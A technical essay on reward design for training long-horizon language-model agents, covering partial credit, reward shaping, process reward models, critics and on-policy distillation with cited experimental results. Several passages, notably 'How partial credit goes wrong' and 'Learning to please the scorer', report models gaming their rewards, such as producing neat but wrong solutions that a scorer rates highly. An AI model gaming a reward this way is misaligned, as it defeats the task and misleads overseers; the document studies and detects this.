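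The researchers varied the horizon h from 1 to 256. With the weights they used, the variance of the total credited to one label is (h + 1)²/4h times the variance of a single reward, or about 64 times at the longest horizon. This growth is roughly linear, as in the calculation with one relevant step. They found that the horizon mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, of the relationship between the compute budget and the best model size. Longer horizons also seemed to lower one of the underlying exponents, but the researchers attribute this to a measurement problem caused by too little training.

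We would expect a change in the coefficient if a longer horizon multiplied the amount of experience needed without changing how that amount scales with model size, much as H does in Cotra's formula. Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on video games and found that the best model for a given amount of compute was consistently smaller than in next-token prediction, sometimes by orders of magnitude. They think longer horizons are the reason, but mention differences in network design as another possibility.

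Agent researchers still rely on this finding. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites it to support matching the number of interactions to an agent's competence instead of always allowing the maximum. The digit experiment only weakly supports any claim about the total resources needed to train on long tasks, because it held difficulty constant and so excluded the effect of falling pass rates.

Direct evidence from language-model agents is less precise. Zhang describes an experiment in which agents trained on a single reward per episode fell into an "echo trap", repeating safe behaviours instead of learning which actions helped. Zhang presents this as one way training can fail, not as a general law about length. To measure such a law, an experiment would have to vary the number of steps at a constant pass rate, and then vary the pass rate at a constant length.

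## Giving partial credit for progress

An all-or-nothing reward gives zero both to an attempt that completes nine stages of a task before failing and to one that fails at the start. Partial credit distinguishes these attempts, so the model can learn from them even when it almost never finishes the task. How much information partial credit adds depends on how the stages depend on each other.

### A task with ten stages

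Suppose a task has ten stages and the model passes each of them half the time. It passes all ten in one attempt out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A pass then carries 10 bits and a failure carries 0.0014, so an all-or-nothing reward carries on average

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

Now suppose the stages form a chain, in which the model can attempt a stage only after passing the one before, and the trainer reports how many stages the model passed before its first failure. Half of all attempts pass none, which is worth 1 bit to learn. A quarter pass exactly one, which is worth 2 bits, and so on. The average is

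1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … + 1/1,024 × 10 + 1/1,024 × 10 ≈ 2 bits

The last two terms are for attempts that fail at the tenth stage and attempts that pass all ten. If the stages are instead independent puzzles and the trainer reports each result separately, each result carries 1 bit, for a total of 10 bits.

| What the trainer reports | Average bits per episode | Compared with all-or-nothing |
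| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether all ten stages passed | 0.011 | 1 |
| Stages passed before the first failure, in a chain | 2.0 | 180 times |
| Number of independent stages passed | 2.7 | 240 times |
| Each independent stage's result | 10 | 900 times |

The chain yields less information than the independent stages because the model usually fails early. It attempts two stages on average, and each attempt yields one bit. Extending the chain to 100 stages would still yield 2 bits, whereas 100 independent stages would yield 100. Adding up the results of independent stages also loses information, since a score of five out of ten could come from any of 252 combinations of passed and failed stages.

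Partial credit adds much less information when the model already passes fairly often. If each task in the hypothetical run has ten stages, the model passes each stage about 87% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward carries 0.81 bits. Reporting the first failed stage raises this to 3.2 bits if each stage depends on the one before, and reporting every result raises it to 5.6 bits if the stages are independent. These increases reduce next-token prediction's advantage in information per FLOP from 4.9 million times to 1.2 million and 720,000 times, respectively. Partial credit therefore leaves pre-training far ahead, but it can make a task usable for training when the model would almost never pass the whole task.

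### Where the credit comes from

Tests are the easiest source of partial credit. Many programming tasks come with dozens, and a trainer can base the reward on the share that pass. The tests have to cover separate parts of the work, because ten tests that all depend on one function pass or fail together and give hardly more information than a single test.

Developers can use checkpoints when a program can verify an intermediate state, such as whether an agent has converted a file correctly before analysing it. Open-ended work such as a research report seldom allows this, so developers can instead have a language model grade the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria, as KLong's developers did for reproduced research papers. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a web-search agent using a judge model that gave each answer one of five grades, from incorrect to fully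 correct. Five grades can carry at most 2.3 bits, but they preferred this to a finer scale because they did not want to rely on the judge for precise numbers.

A trainer can also extract milestones from a task's worked solution, such as the intermediate results in a proof. This works even when no program can check the steps, but somebody must have solved the task first.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

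Extra rewards can change what a model learns to do. In a well-known 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, because each lap earned it another bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s of the task that might represent how close the agent is to its goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

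F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, the agent gains potential when it moves towards the goal and pays it back when it moves away, so riding in a circle earns nothing.

When the bonuses are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, for episodes of finite length, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every final state. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the task, so they cannot affect which policy (way of choosing actions) scores best.

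The same holds for each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the value after shaping as Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best.

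The potential can also depend on what the agent has done so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds potentials from the subgoals an agent has reached. In the ten-stage task, a trainer could raise Φ by 0.1 for each stage passed. An attempt that fails after passing six stages then collects 0.1 six times and loses 0.6 when it ends, so its total is zero, the same as if it had failed at the first stage.

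This makes potential-based shaping useless to an algorithm such as GRPO if it adds all of an episode's rewards into one number. Shaping does affect a policy gradient that credits each step only with later rewards, but it acts as a baseline. It can reduce the noise in the updates without changing their average, which is zero for a task the model never passes. Learners with a value function can benefit more, because the bonuses guide them towards promising states before they first reach the goal.

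Trainers who want to reward unfinished work must therefore give up the exact guarantee or find another one. A common compromise is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that this stops an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but can still change which route it takes. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can favour longer episodes.

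### Progressive point matching

In September 2026, Fu and colleagues proposed a method that gives unfinished attempts credit for their progress. A language model first breaks a reference solution into "reasoning points", such as a lemma or an intermediate value. The trainer then cuts each attempt into segments, and a judge model counts how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. A segment's reward is the increase in that count, so tokens in segments that reach new points can receive a different advantage from tokens in segments that don't.

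A simple count of the points reached would penalise an attempt that skipped most of them but found the answer by a different route. The method therefore records which points lead to which others, and an attempt that reaches a later point also gets credit for those that lead to it. An attempt that reaches the answer gets credit for every point. Fu and colleagues prove that, if some policy always reaches the answer, the policies with the highest partial credit are exactly those with the highest outcome reward.

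On hard tasks, partial credit and an outcome reward can favour different approaches. Suppose a full solution earns ten points. One approach finishes half the time and otherwise earns nothing, so it averages five points. Another reliably earns six points but never finishes. Partial credit favours the second approach, even though only the first ever earns an outcome reward.

The researchers began with two kinds of task in which each stage is easy to check. In Multi-Countdown, the model solves several separate puzzles, combining four numbers to reach a target in each. In Matrix Manipulation, it applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, and each operation depends on the ones before. The models had 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and were allowed 512 tokens per stage.

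They compared the three rewards covered by their theorem: an all-or-nothing outcome reward, a single score for the share of stages completed, and a separate reward for each turn. The per-turn reward consistently beat the outcome reward, and its lead grew exponentially with the number of stages. The lead grew more slowly in Matrix Manipulation, as their theorem and the ten-stage example would suggest for a chain.

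They then used generated maths problems that require 8, 16 or 24 operations and don't divide naturally into turns, so they cut each attempt into four chunks of equal length. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on 400 million tokens. Every scheme below the second row also included the outcome reward.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
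| None (base model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each chunk | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, one score per chunk | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, scoring each chunk was slightly worse than scoring only the final answer, but it gave about five times the success rate at 16 operations and twice the rate at 24. Unlike in the simpler environments, the advantage of partial credit did not keep growing as the problems got longer.

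The result also depended on whether training used GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, which cut the success rate at 24 operations from 19.1% to 7.1%. A developer who added the new reward to an ordinary GRPO setup could easily conclude that the reward didn't work.

### Problems the model almost never solves

The hardest test used 382 maths problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts but could sometimes solve when given the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution. About 95% of attempts were usable for training with progressive point matching, compared with about 0.2% with outcome rewards alone.

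During training, attempts could use up to 4,096 tokens. The researchers then tested the model with a limit of 16,384 tokens, apparently on the same problems. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. Outcome-only training changed neither figure. The best competing method, which starts some attempts partway through a reference solution, reached 1.2% and 6.3%.

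A success rate of 3.5% is still poor, but it may be enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to continue. A group of eight attempts would now include a success on about one problem in seven, up from one in 43.

The benefit was smaller on new problems. In a separate experiment with an easier set, progressive point matching raised the success rate on the training problems from 15.6% to 25.8%, while GRPO with outcome rewards reached 20.3%. On held-out problems from the same collection, progressive point matching scored 45.9% and GRPO scored 44.1%. On the 2025 AIME competition, GRPO did better, scoring 56.0% to progressive point matching's 53.5%.

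Progressive point matching needs a reference solution for every task. In the maths experiments, more capable Gemini models wrote the solutions. The hypothetical run would need 10,000 of them. If each task takes a skilled person one working day, writing them would take about 40 person-years. A stronger model could do the work more cheaply, but the developer of the strongest model may not have one. Judging attempts also takes compute. Judging a million-token attempt at four points means reading 2.5 million tokens in total, unless the judge can reuse its earlier processing.

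Fu and colleagues trained the model to imitate reference solutions, and its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 51.0% to 9.8%. The solutions were finished write-ups without the reasoning that produced them, so imitation may have taught the model to skip that step. Using the solutions only to award credit let the model reason in its own way.

### Rewards for models of different sizes

Partial credit may also suit some models better than others. In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* with TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. An agent looks up flights, hotels and other details, then writes an itinerary that must meet the customer's requirements and follow common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel. The agent succeeds only if the itinerary passes every check.

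The researchers compared four rewards. The outcome reward gave credit only for a fully correct plan. The coarse reward also gave credit for meeting all the requirements in either category. The dense reward added credit for the share of individual checks passed, and the staged reward began as the dense reward and ended as the outcome reward. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test plans that succeeded.

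| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome | Coarse | Dense | Staged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

The staged reward did best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest, which did best with the dense reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while larger ones can use detailed feedback directly. The outcome reward came within 3.3 points of the best score at every size, and with 1,000 test plans, chance alone can easily produce a gap of two or three points. Their claim that outcome-only rewards are insufficient is therefore too strong.

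There was little need for partial credit in this study because the models had already learned from 1,198 successful plans written by a stronger model, which raised their success rates from almost zero to between 7% and 20%. Those plans averaged about 10,000 tokens and nine tool calls, so the tasks were also far shorter than the million-token episodes in the hypothetical run.

Another experiment suggests that partial credit cannot replace easier tasks. With the staged reward, which gives dense credit early in training, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after training on hard requests alone.

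The researchers also tested the models on factual questions that required searching Wikipedia. The dense reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the coarse reward raised it to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting caused by very dense rewards. But density alone does not explain the pattern, because the outcome reward, the sparsest of the four, also lowered the score, to 38.7%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.6% with either reward.

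### How partial credit goes wrong

A model can collect points without finishing the task. When Fu and colleagues removed the final-answer reward from their 24-operation experiment and rewarded the model only for points reached, the success rate fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the base model's 5.7%. They had included that reward to teach the model to format its answer properly and give it within the token limit. Trainers can spot this problem by tracking both the partial score and the completion rate. If the score rises while the completion rate stays flat, the model is probably learning to collect points.

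Rewarding effort carries a similar risk, since an agent can earn the reward by making pointless searches. Nong and colleagues therefore gave a bonus for searching only when the answer itself earned some reward, and capped the bonus at 15% of the answer's score. With that cap, extra searches can't make an answer outscore one with a higher grade, if neither is penalized. Their agent improved from 51.1% to 59.8% on one search benchmark, but they also changed how it managed its context, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

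Partial credit can also fail to stop a model from giving up too early. When Fu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per attempt during training on the hardest problems, the model began to guess answers and stop. A sudden drop in the length of attempts is a warning sign of this behavior. With 4,096 tokens, the model almost never reached an answer, so nearly all its reward came from intermediate points. In the later test with 16,384 tokens, the model trained with the shorter limit solved more problems at least once in eight attempts (14.8% compared with 12.5%), although it did slightly worse on single attempts.

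Rubrics can reward work that looks good but achieves little. In the closest measured case, rewarding logical consistency reduced success on the eight-operation problems to 32.9%, from 68.4% when only the final answer was rewarded. A model can satisfy a judge of logical consistency with correct statements that bring it no closer to a solution. The scores do not establish that this happened, but the judge was clearly rewarding something other than progress.

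To check a judge, Fu and colleagues gave the model increasingly long parts of a reference solution and measured how often it could finish from there. A good judge's score should rise with that success rate. The rank correlation between score and success rate was 0.856 for their chosen judge prompt and 0.768 for a standard rubric prompt. This check only works on tasks the model can finish with enough help. For work with no definite answer, a trainer would have to have people read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts.

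Milestones can also deny credit to a better solution. In one version of progressive point matching, the model earned credit only if it reached the points in the same order as the reference solution. Its success rate on the hardest problems was 0.04%, compared with 0.4% for the base model and 3.5% when any order counted. The researchers suggest that the model may have been unable to produce some of the reference solution's points. Trainers can check whether many successful attempts miss several milestones, which would mean the milestones exclude valid solutions.

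None of these checks works if the trainer measures success with the same signal that supplies the reward. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) identify as an open problem that training rewards and evaluations may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. They also cite findings that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, came from weak tests or leaked training data. A model trained on the share of tests passed therefore needs a separate set of tests that never contributes to its reward.

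## Scoring individual steps

Partial credit needs milestones, and most of the work in a long task falls between them. Two kinds of model can score every step. A process reward model scores the step itself, for example by whether a line of algebra is correct. A value function, or critic, estimates the episode's final reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, that estimate is the chance of passing from the current point. People often confuse the two because both are usually language models adapted to output a number.

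A process reward model can learn from human labels on individual steps, which can add information that the outcome rewards don't contain. Suppose an attempt in the hypothetical run has 100 steps and a reviewer reports where the first mistake is, if there is one. With a 25% pass rate, and a first mistake equally likely at any step of a failed attempt, the report carries 5.8 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for the pass/fail result alone. Next-token prediction's advantage in information per FLOP then falls from 4.9 million times to about 690,000 times.

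A critic learns from the results of past episodes, so it adds no information about the task beyond those results and what the network learned in pre-training. It helps by pooling results across episodes. Suppose one kind of plan leads to a pass 30% of the time and another 20%. If a group of 16 attempts splits evenly between them, the measured difference has a standard error of 21 percentage points, too large to reliably detect the true difference of 10. Over 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. The critic can then apply what it has learned to a single new attempt, provided it can identify which kind of plan the attempt is using.

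### From estimates to advantages

A step's advantage is the change in estimated value across that step. The table traces a programming task that starts with a 25% chance of success.

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the right file | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Rewrites the wrong function | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Reads the failing test | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
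| Undoes the change and fixes the fault | 0.35 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| Submits the program, which passes | 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 |

The advantages of the five steps add up to +0.75. Subtracting the group's average reward would have given each step an advantage of +0.75. With the critic, training discourages the mistaken rewrite even though the attempt passed.

Developers can also combine the critic's estimates with the final result by adding later changes in value to a step's advantage. They multiply each successive change by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the mistaken rewrite gets −0.30. At λ = 1, it gets the final reward minus the estimate before the step, or +0.60. A higher λ relies less on the critic and more on the final result, which is accurate but reflects everything that happened after the step.

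An exact critic would remove most of the noise that comes from giving every step the same advantage. The changes in its estimates from step to step divide the reward's variance among the steps, so in a 100-step task the variance enters the update about once instead of 100 times. The task would then need roughly a hundredth as many episodes to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. However, an exact critic would not solve the problem of falling pass rates. If a model never passes a task, the correct estimate is zero at every step, so every advantage is also zero.

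### Stopping before the end

A critic also lets developers train on unfinished episodes. Suppose they stop an attempt after 250,000 of its million tokens, when the critic's estimate is 0.40. The steps so far share a total advantage of +0.15. By the FLOP formula, four such attempts use as much compute as one complete attempt, and at 20 tokens a second, each shortened attempt takes three and a half hours instead of 14. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this idea to update a language model while it is still generating its responses.

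Any error in the last estimate goes directly into the update. If the true chance of success at the cut-off is 0.30, the steps should receive a total of +0.05, and the critic's error has tripled that. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that truncation caused a large bias in simulated robotics and a strategy game, and reduced the bias by using only part of each truncated estimate. Developers also have to let some episodes run to the end, because only complete episodes give the critic results to learn from and train the model on the later steps.

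### Early comparisons on maths problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome feedback for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The model got 22.3% of final answers wrong when it imitated human-written solutions and 23.5% wrong when it learned only from whether its final answers were right. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with a correct answer, 11.4% contained a mistake after imitation and 19.8% after learning from final answers alone, although the annotators' disagreements leave wide ranges around both figures.

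The researchers also paid people to find the first major mistake in the model's solutions, which gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers alone, then used each for reinforcement learning. The final-answer error rate was 12.9% with step labels and 12.7% without, and the reasoning error rate was 3.8% with step labels and 3.4% without. The step labels therefore brought no measurable benefit in this comparison.

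The outcome-trained reward model had learned a value function, which predicted after each step whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions matched the human judgements of steps more closely than the final results it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. On short school problems, a bad step may be easy to recognise from its content.

OpenAI then collected far more labels on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), people labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model trained on these labels selected from as many as 1,860 finished solutions per problem, and its selection was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat an outcome-trained model, but the two had learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment that trained both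 kinds of model on the same solutions, the one trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data.

This experiment mainly tested how well a scorer chooses among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't measure how many training episodes step labels would save. They did find a saving in labels, which were about 2.6 times as efficient when the researchers chose convincing wrong solutions to label instead of choosing at random.

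Labelling every step of a long task takes a lot of reviewer time. If each episode in the hypothetical run has 100 steps and a reviewer needs one minute per step, labelling all 160,000 episodes would take about 130 person-years. Developers would instead label a sample and train a scorer on it. The result would then depend on how well the scorer judges unlabelled steps.

### DeepSeek's negative result

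*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automated labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the training system.

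DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with OpenAI's result. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefits were limited compared with the extra compute they required. DeepSeek also tried tree search guided by a value model, but had trouble training a value model accurate enough to keep improving the system.

The report doesn't give measurements for these experiments, and it says the failures don't rule the methods out. The experiments also used reasoning problems with checkable answers, where outcome rewards already worked well. The first reason applies less to agents, whose actions, such as running a command or opening a file, divide an episode into natural steps. Judging those steps is still difficult. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods Zhang examined in detail, 32 address the lack of a reliable way to check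 intermediate steps.

### The return of critics

Before GRPO, developers of language models commonly used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a critic alongside the model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains that developers dropped the critic because an accurate one was difficult and expensive to train. If the critic in the hypothetical run is as large as the model, training it takes about 6N FLOP per token on top of the usual 8N. The critic then saves compute only if it reduces the number of episodes by more than 43%.

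The case for scoring individual steps is stronger on long tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO uses the average reward from the start of the task as its baseline throughout the episode. In the programming example, the baseline would still be 0.25 after the agent had fixed the fault and had an 80% chance of passing.

Taylor and Taylor argue that critics allow training before an episode ends, reduce the noise in updates, and fit well with agents that summarise their own history. At Meta, Ross Taylor's team started its critic from a strong model for predicting outcomes, so that its estimates were useful from the start. He reports good but unpublished maths results, and Taylor and Taylor give no measurements to support the argument for long tasks.

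Critics can also replace groups of attempts. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAO that makes one attempt per task and compares its result with a critic's estimate. Training no longer has to wait for the slowest of 16 attempts, and the same amount of generation could cover 16 times as many tasks, if the developer has that many.

### Poor estimates early in an episode

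In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well an ordinary PPO critic ranks individual actions. They stopped agents at various points, sampled alternative actions and continued the episode from each one to the end several times, then compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the results. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the episode and was close to random guessing for the earliest decisions. It also fluctuated during training.

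This is the pattern to expect if later events obscure the effect of an early choice, as in Emadi's analysis. A critic can predict results reasonably well on average and still rank two actions wrongly, because the ranking depends on the small difference between their values. If one action has a 27% chance of success and the other 25%, an error of three points in either estimate can reverse the order.

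On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 54.4% with PPO, 72.8% with GRPO and 86.1% with GiGPO, which uses no critic. *TRCA* (2026) explains that GiGPO finds states that several attempts passed through and compares the actions that followed. This requires no additional episodes, but it depends on states recurring. They recur often in a small simulated house, but two attempts at a long programming job are unlikely to produce identical sets of files.

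To make a critic more reliable, Liu and colleagues train it to predict success explicitly as well as total reward. They give the success prediction less weight when it is inaccurate. The weight is the product of two measures of accuracy, each between 0 and 1. A critic whose error is only a fifth lower than that of a constant guess scores about 0.2 on both, so its success prediction gets a weight of 0.04. Their method, SCALE, beat the methods it was compared with in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points. It requires the critic but no extra episodes.

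Making the critic larger may not help. In controlled experiments, *Bringing Value Models Back* found that a critic's error did not fall reliably with size and depended heavily on the random seed. It proposes a critic that reasons in writing before giving an estimate, which requires generating extra text for every step scored. *ProAct* (2026) instead estimates values by simulating how an episode might continue, because learned critics gave noisy estimates on long agent tasks.

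### Re-running from intermediate points

Developers can measure the value of an intermediate point by restarting the model there several times and counting how often it passes. Each continuation produces a new result, so this method adds information that a critic's estimate does not. A continuation from the 900,000-token mark of a million-token episode generates only 100,000 tokens but can still provide up to one bit, ten times as much per token as a fresh attempt. However, that information concerns only the choices made after the restart.

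Measuring many points takes a lot of compute. Suppose the hypothetical model makes 16 continuations from each of four evenly spaced points in an episode. The continuations total 32 million tokens and take eight times as much compute as generating and training on the original episode. Doing this at all 100 steps would take about 200 times as much. If the true pass rate at a point is 25%, the estimate from its 16 continuations still has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

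The developer also has to restore the environment, which Zhang distinguishes from giving the model the same text again. If the agent had deleted a file or changed a database, the text alone would not bring back the earlier state. In the worst case, a comparison based only on the text can't establish whether an action helped or hurt.

Jiang and colleagues' method, FOCUS, combines re-running with a critic. Their agents periodically summarise their history, and each stretch of work between summaries counts as one step. FOCUS restarts the agent where another result should improve the value estimates most. It then averages the critic's estimate with the results of the continuations, counting the estimate as one more result. If the critic estimates 0.40 and one of three continuations passes, the new estimate is (0.40 + 1)/4 = 0.35. The results also train the critic for later episodes.

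The researchers compared FOCUS with GRPO and with VinePPO, which uses re-runs instead of a critic. All three had the same generation budget. The table shows a 9-billion-parameter model's test accuracy at applying legal rules, searching a fixed collection of documents and finding the file responsible for a software problem.

| Method | Legal rules | Document search | Finding the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
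| No reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 29.7 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 52.4 | 48.2 | 70.1 |
| VinePPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 67.8 |
| FOCUS | 56.5 | 55.4 | 72.4 |

VinePPO did worse than GRPO on all three, presumably because its better estimates didn't make up for having fewer fresh attempts. The choice of restart points also mattered. When FOCUS chose them at random, its accuracy on legal rules was 52.7%, almost the same as GRPO's.

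FOCUS's lead over GRPO on document search has a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 12.1 points. On finding the file, the interval includes zero. It also includes zero for a 27-billion-parameter model on legal rules, where FOCUS scored 76.3% and GRPO 74.3%. The budget covers only generation, not the additional compute the critic uses. Because the comparison measures accuracy at a fixed budget, it doesn't show how many episodes FOCUS would save in reaching a given score.

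Late in training, agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer soon after summarising their history, even when they still had material to read. Agents trained with the other methods largely avoided this. The researchers suspect that rewarding whole episodes made it easy to reinforce these early submissions.

### Step scores when every attempt fails

A process reward model can be most useful where outcome rewards give no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures. If all eight fail, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores their steps instead. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH set.

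The method gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt, then compares that sum with the average over all steps in the group. This can reward a step that makes good work possible later, but it also favours early steps simply because more scores follow them. If an attempt has ten equally good steps, each scoring 0.8, the first gets a sum of 8.0 and the last gets 0.8. In a group of such attempts, the average sum is 4.4, so training reinforces the first half of each attempt and discourages the second.

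The next table gives the smaller model's average accuracy over six sets of maths problems. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects a bias in its updates.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answer only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one score, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Step scores multiplied into one score, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
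| Separate step scores, on every problem | 21.7 |
| Separate step scores, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the scorer has influence. With that restriction in place, scoring steps separately adds only 1.1 points. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO, which needs no scorer, is 1.2 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% with GRPO to 43.6%.

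The researchers describe these gains as about 20% and 12%, but those figures are averages of the relative gains on each problem set. The 12% average includes a 50% gain on the AIME competition, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10% because the model solved three of the 30 problems instead of two.

A scorer as large as the hypothetical model would take 2N FLOP per token to read an attempt, a quarter of what it takes to generate the attempt and train on it. The scorer would be needed for only 1% of groups at a 25% pass rate, but for 85% at a 1% pass rate. At the lower rate, the model would train on those groups instead of discarding them, and the run would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 3.4 times as much as if the developer dropped them. The failed attempts would then produce updates, though these would be only as good as the scorer's judgement. Agrawal and colleagues tested this only on mathematics,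 with responses of at most 2,048 tokens, so their results don't establish how well it would work on long agent tasks.

### Learning to please the scorer

The worst result in the VeriGate comparison, 10.0%, came from replacing the final-answer reward with the process reward model's score. That score rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The trained model had learned to write long, neatly structured solutions that the process reward model rated highly, whether or not they were right. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell much less, from 42.0% to 40.9%. But that run trained only a small adapter, so the model's larger size may not explain the smaller drop.

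A second scorer can help detect the problem. The model trained to get high scores from the first scorer averaged 0.51 from it, but only 0.03 from an independent one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models answered fewer than 2% of the test problems correctly, so agreement between scorers is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

VeriGate's advantages don't change if a writing habit multiplies every step's score in a group by the same positive factor, or adds the same amount to every sum of scores. They generally do change if the habit adds the same amount to each step's score, because the sums for early steps include more scores. The advantages are also no longer protected when only some attempts have the habit. Adding up later scores can even encourage padding, since an attempt with 20 mediocre steps scored 0.5 each starts with a sum of 10, while one with five good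 steps scored 0.9 each starts with 4.5.

A critic is less exposed to this problem because it keeps learning from results. If a model finds a situation that the critic overrates, the failures that follow will lower the estimate. A process reward model that stays fixed during training isn't corrected this way. The critic's correction still depends on episodes finishing, so the more often a developer stops them early to save compute, the longer a mistaken estimate can last.

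## Learning from written feedback and token-level scores

A critic or a process reward model turns each step into one number. The record of an attempt contains much more, including error messages, test results and the model's own reasoning. Some methods use this record by having a model score every token, and others have a model describe in words what went wrong. Both can add a lot of information per episode, but that information must already be in the record or in the model that evaluates it.

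### On-policy distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to behave like another (the teacher). Usually the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student attempts the task, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it produced.
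2. The teacher reads the attempt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. The trainer subtracts one from the other, on a logarithmic scale, to get an advantage for each token:

Aₜ = log π_teacher(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) − log π_student(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

4. A policy gradient applies these advantages token by token.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.3 bits, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong answer, which was predictable from that reasoning.

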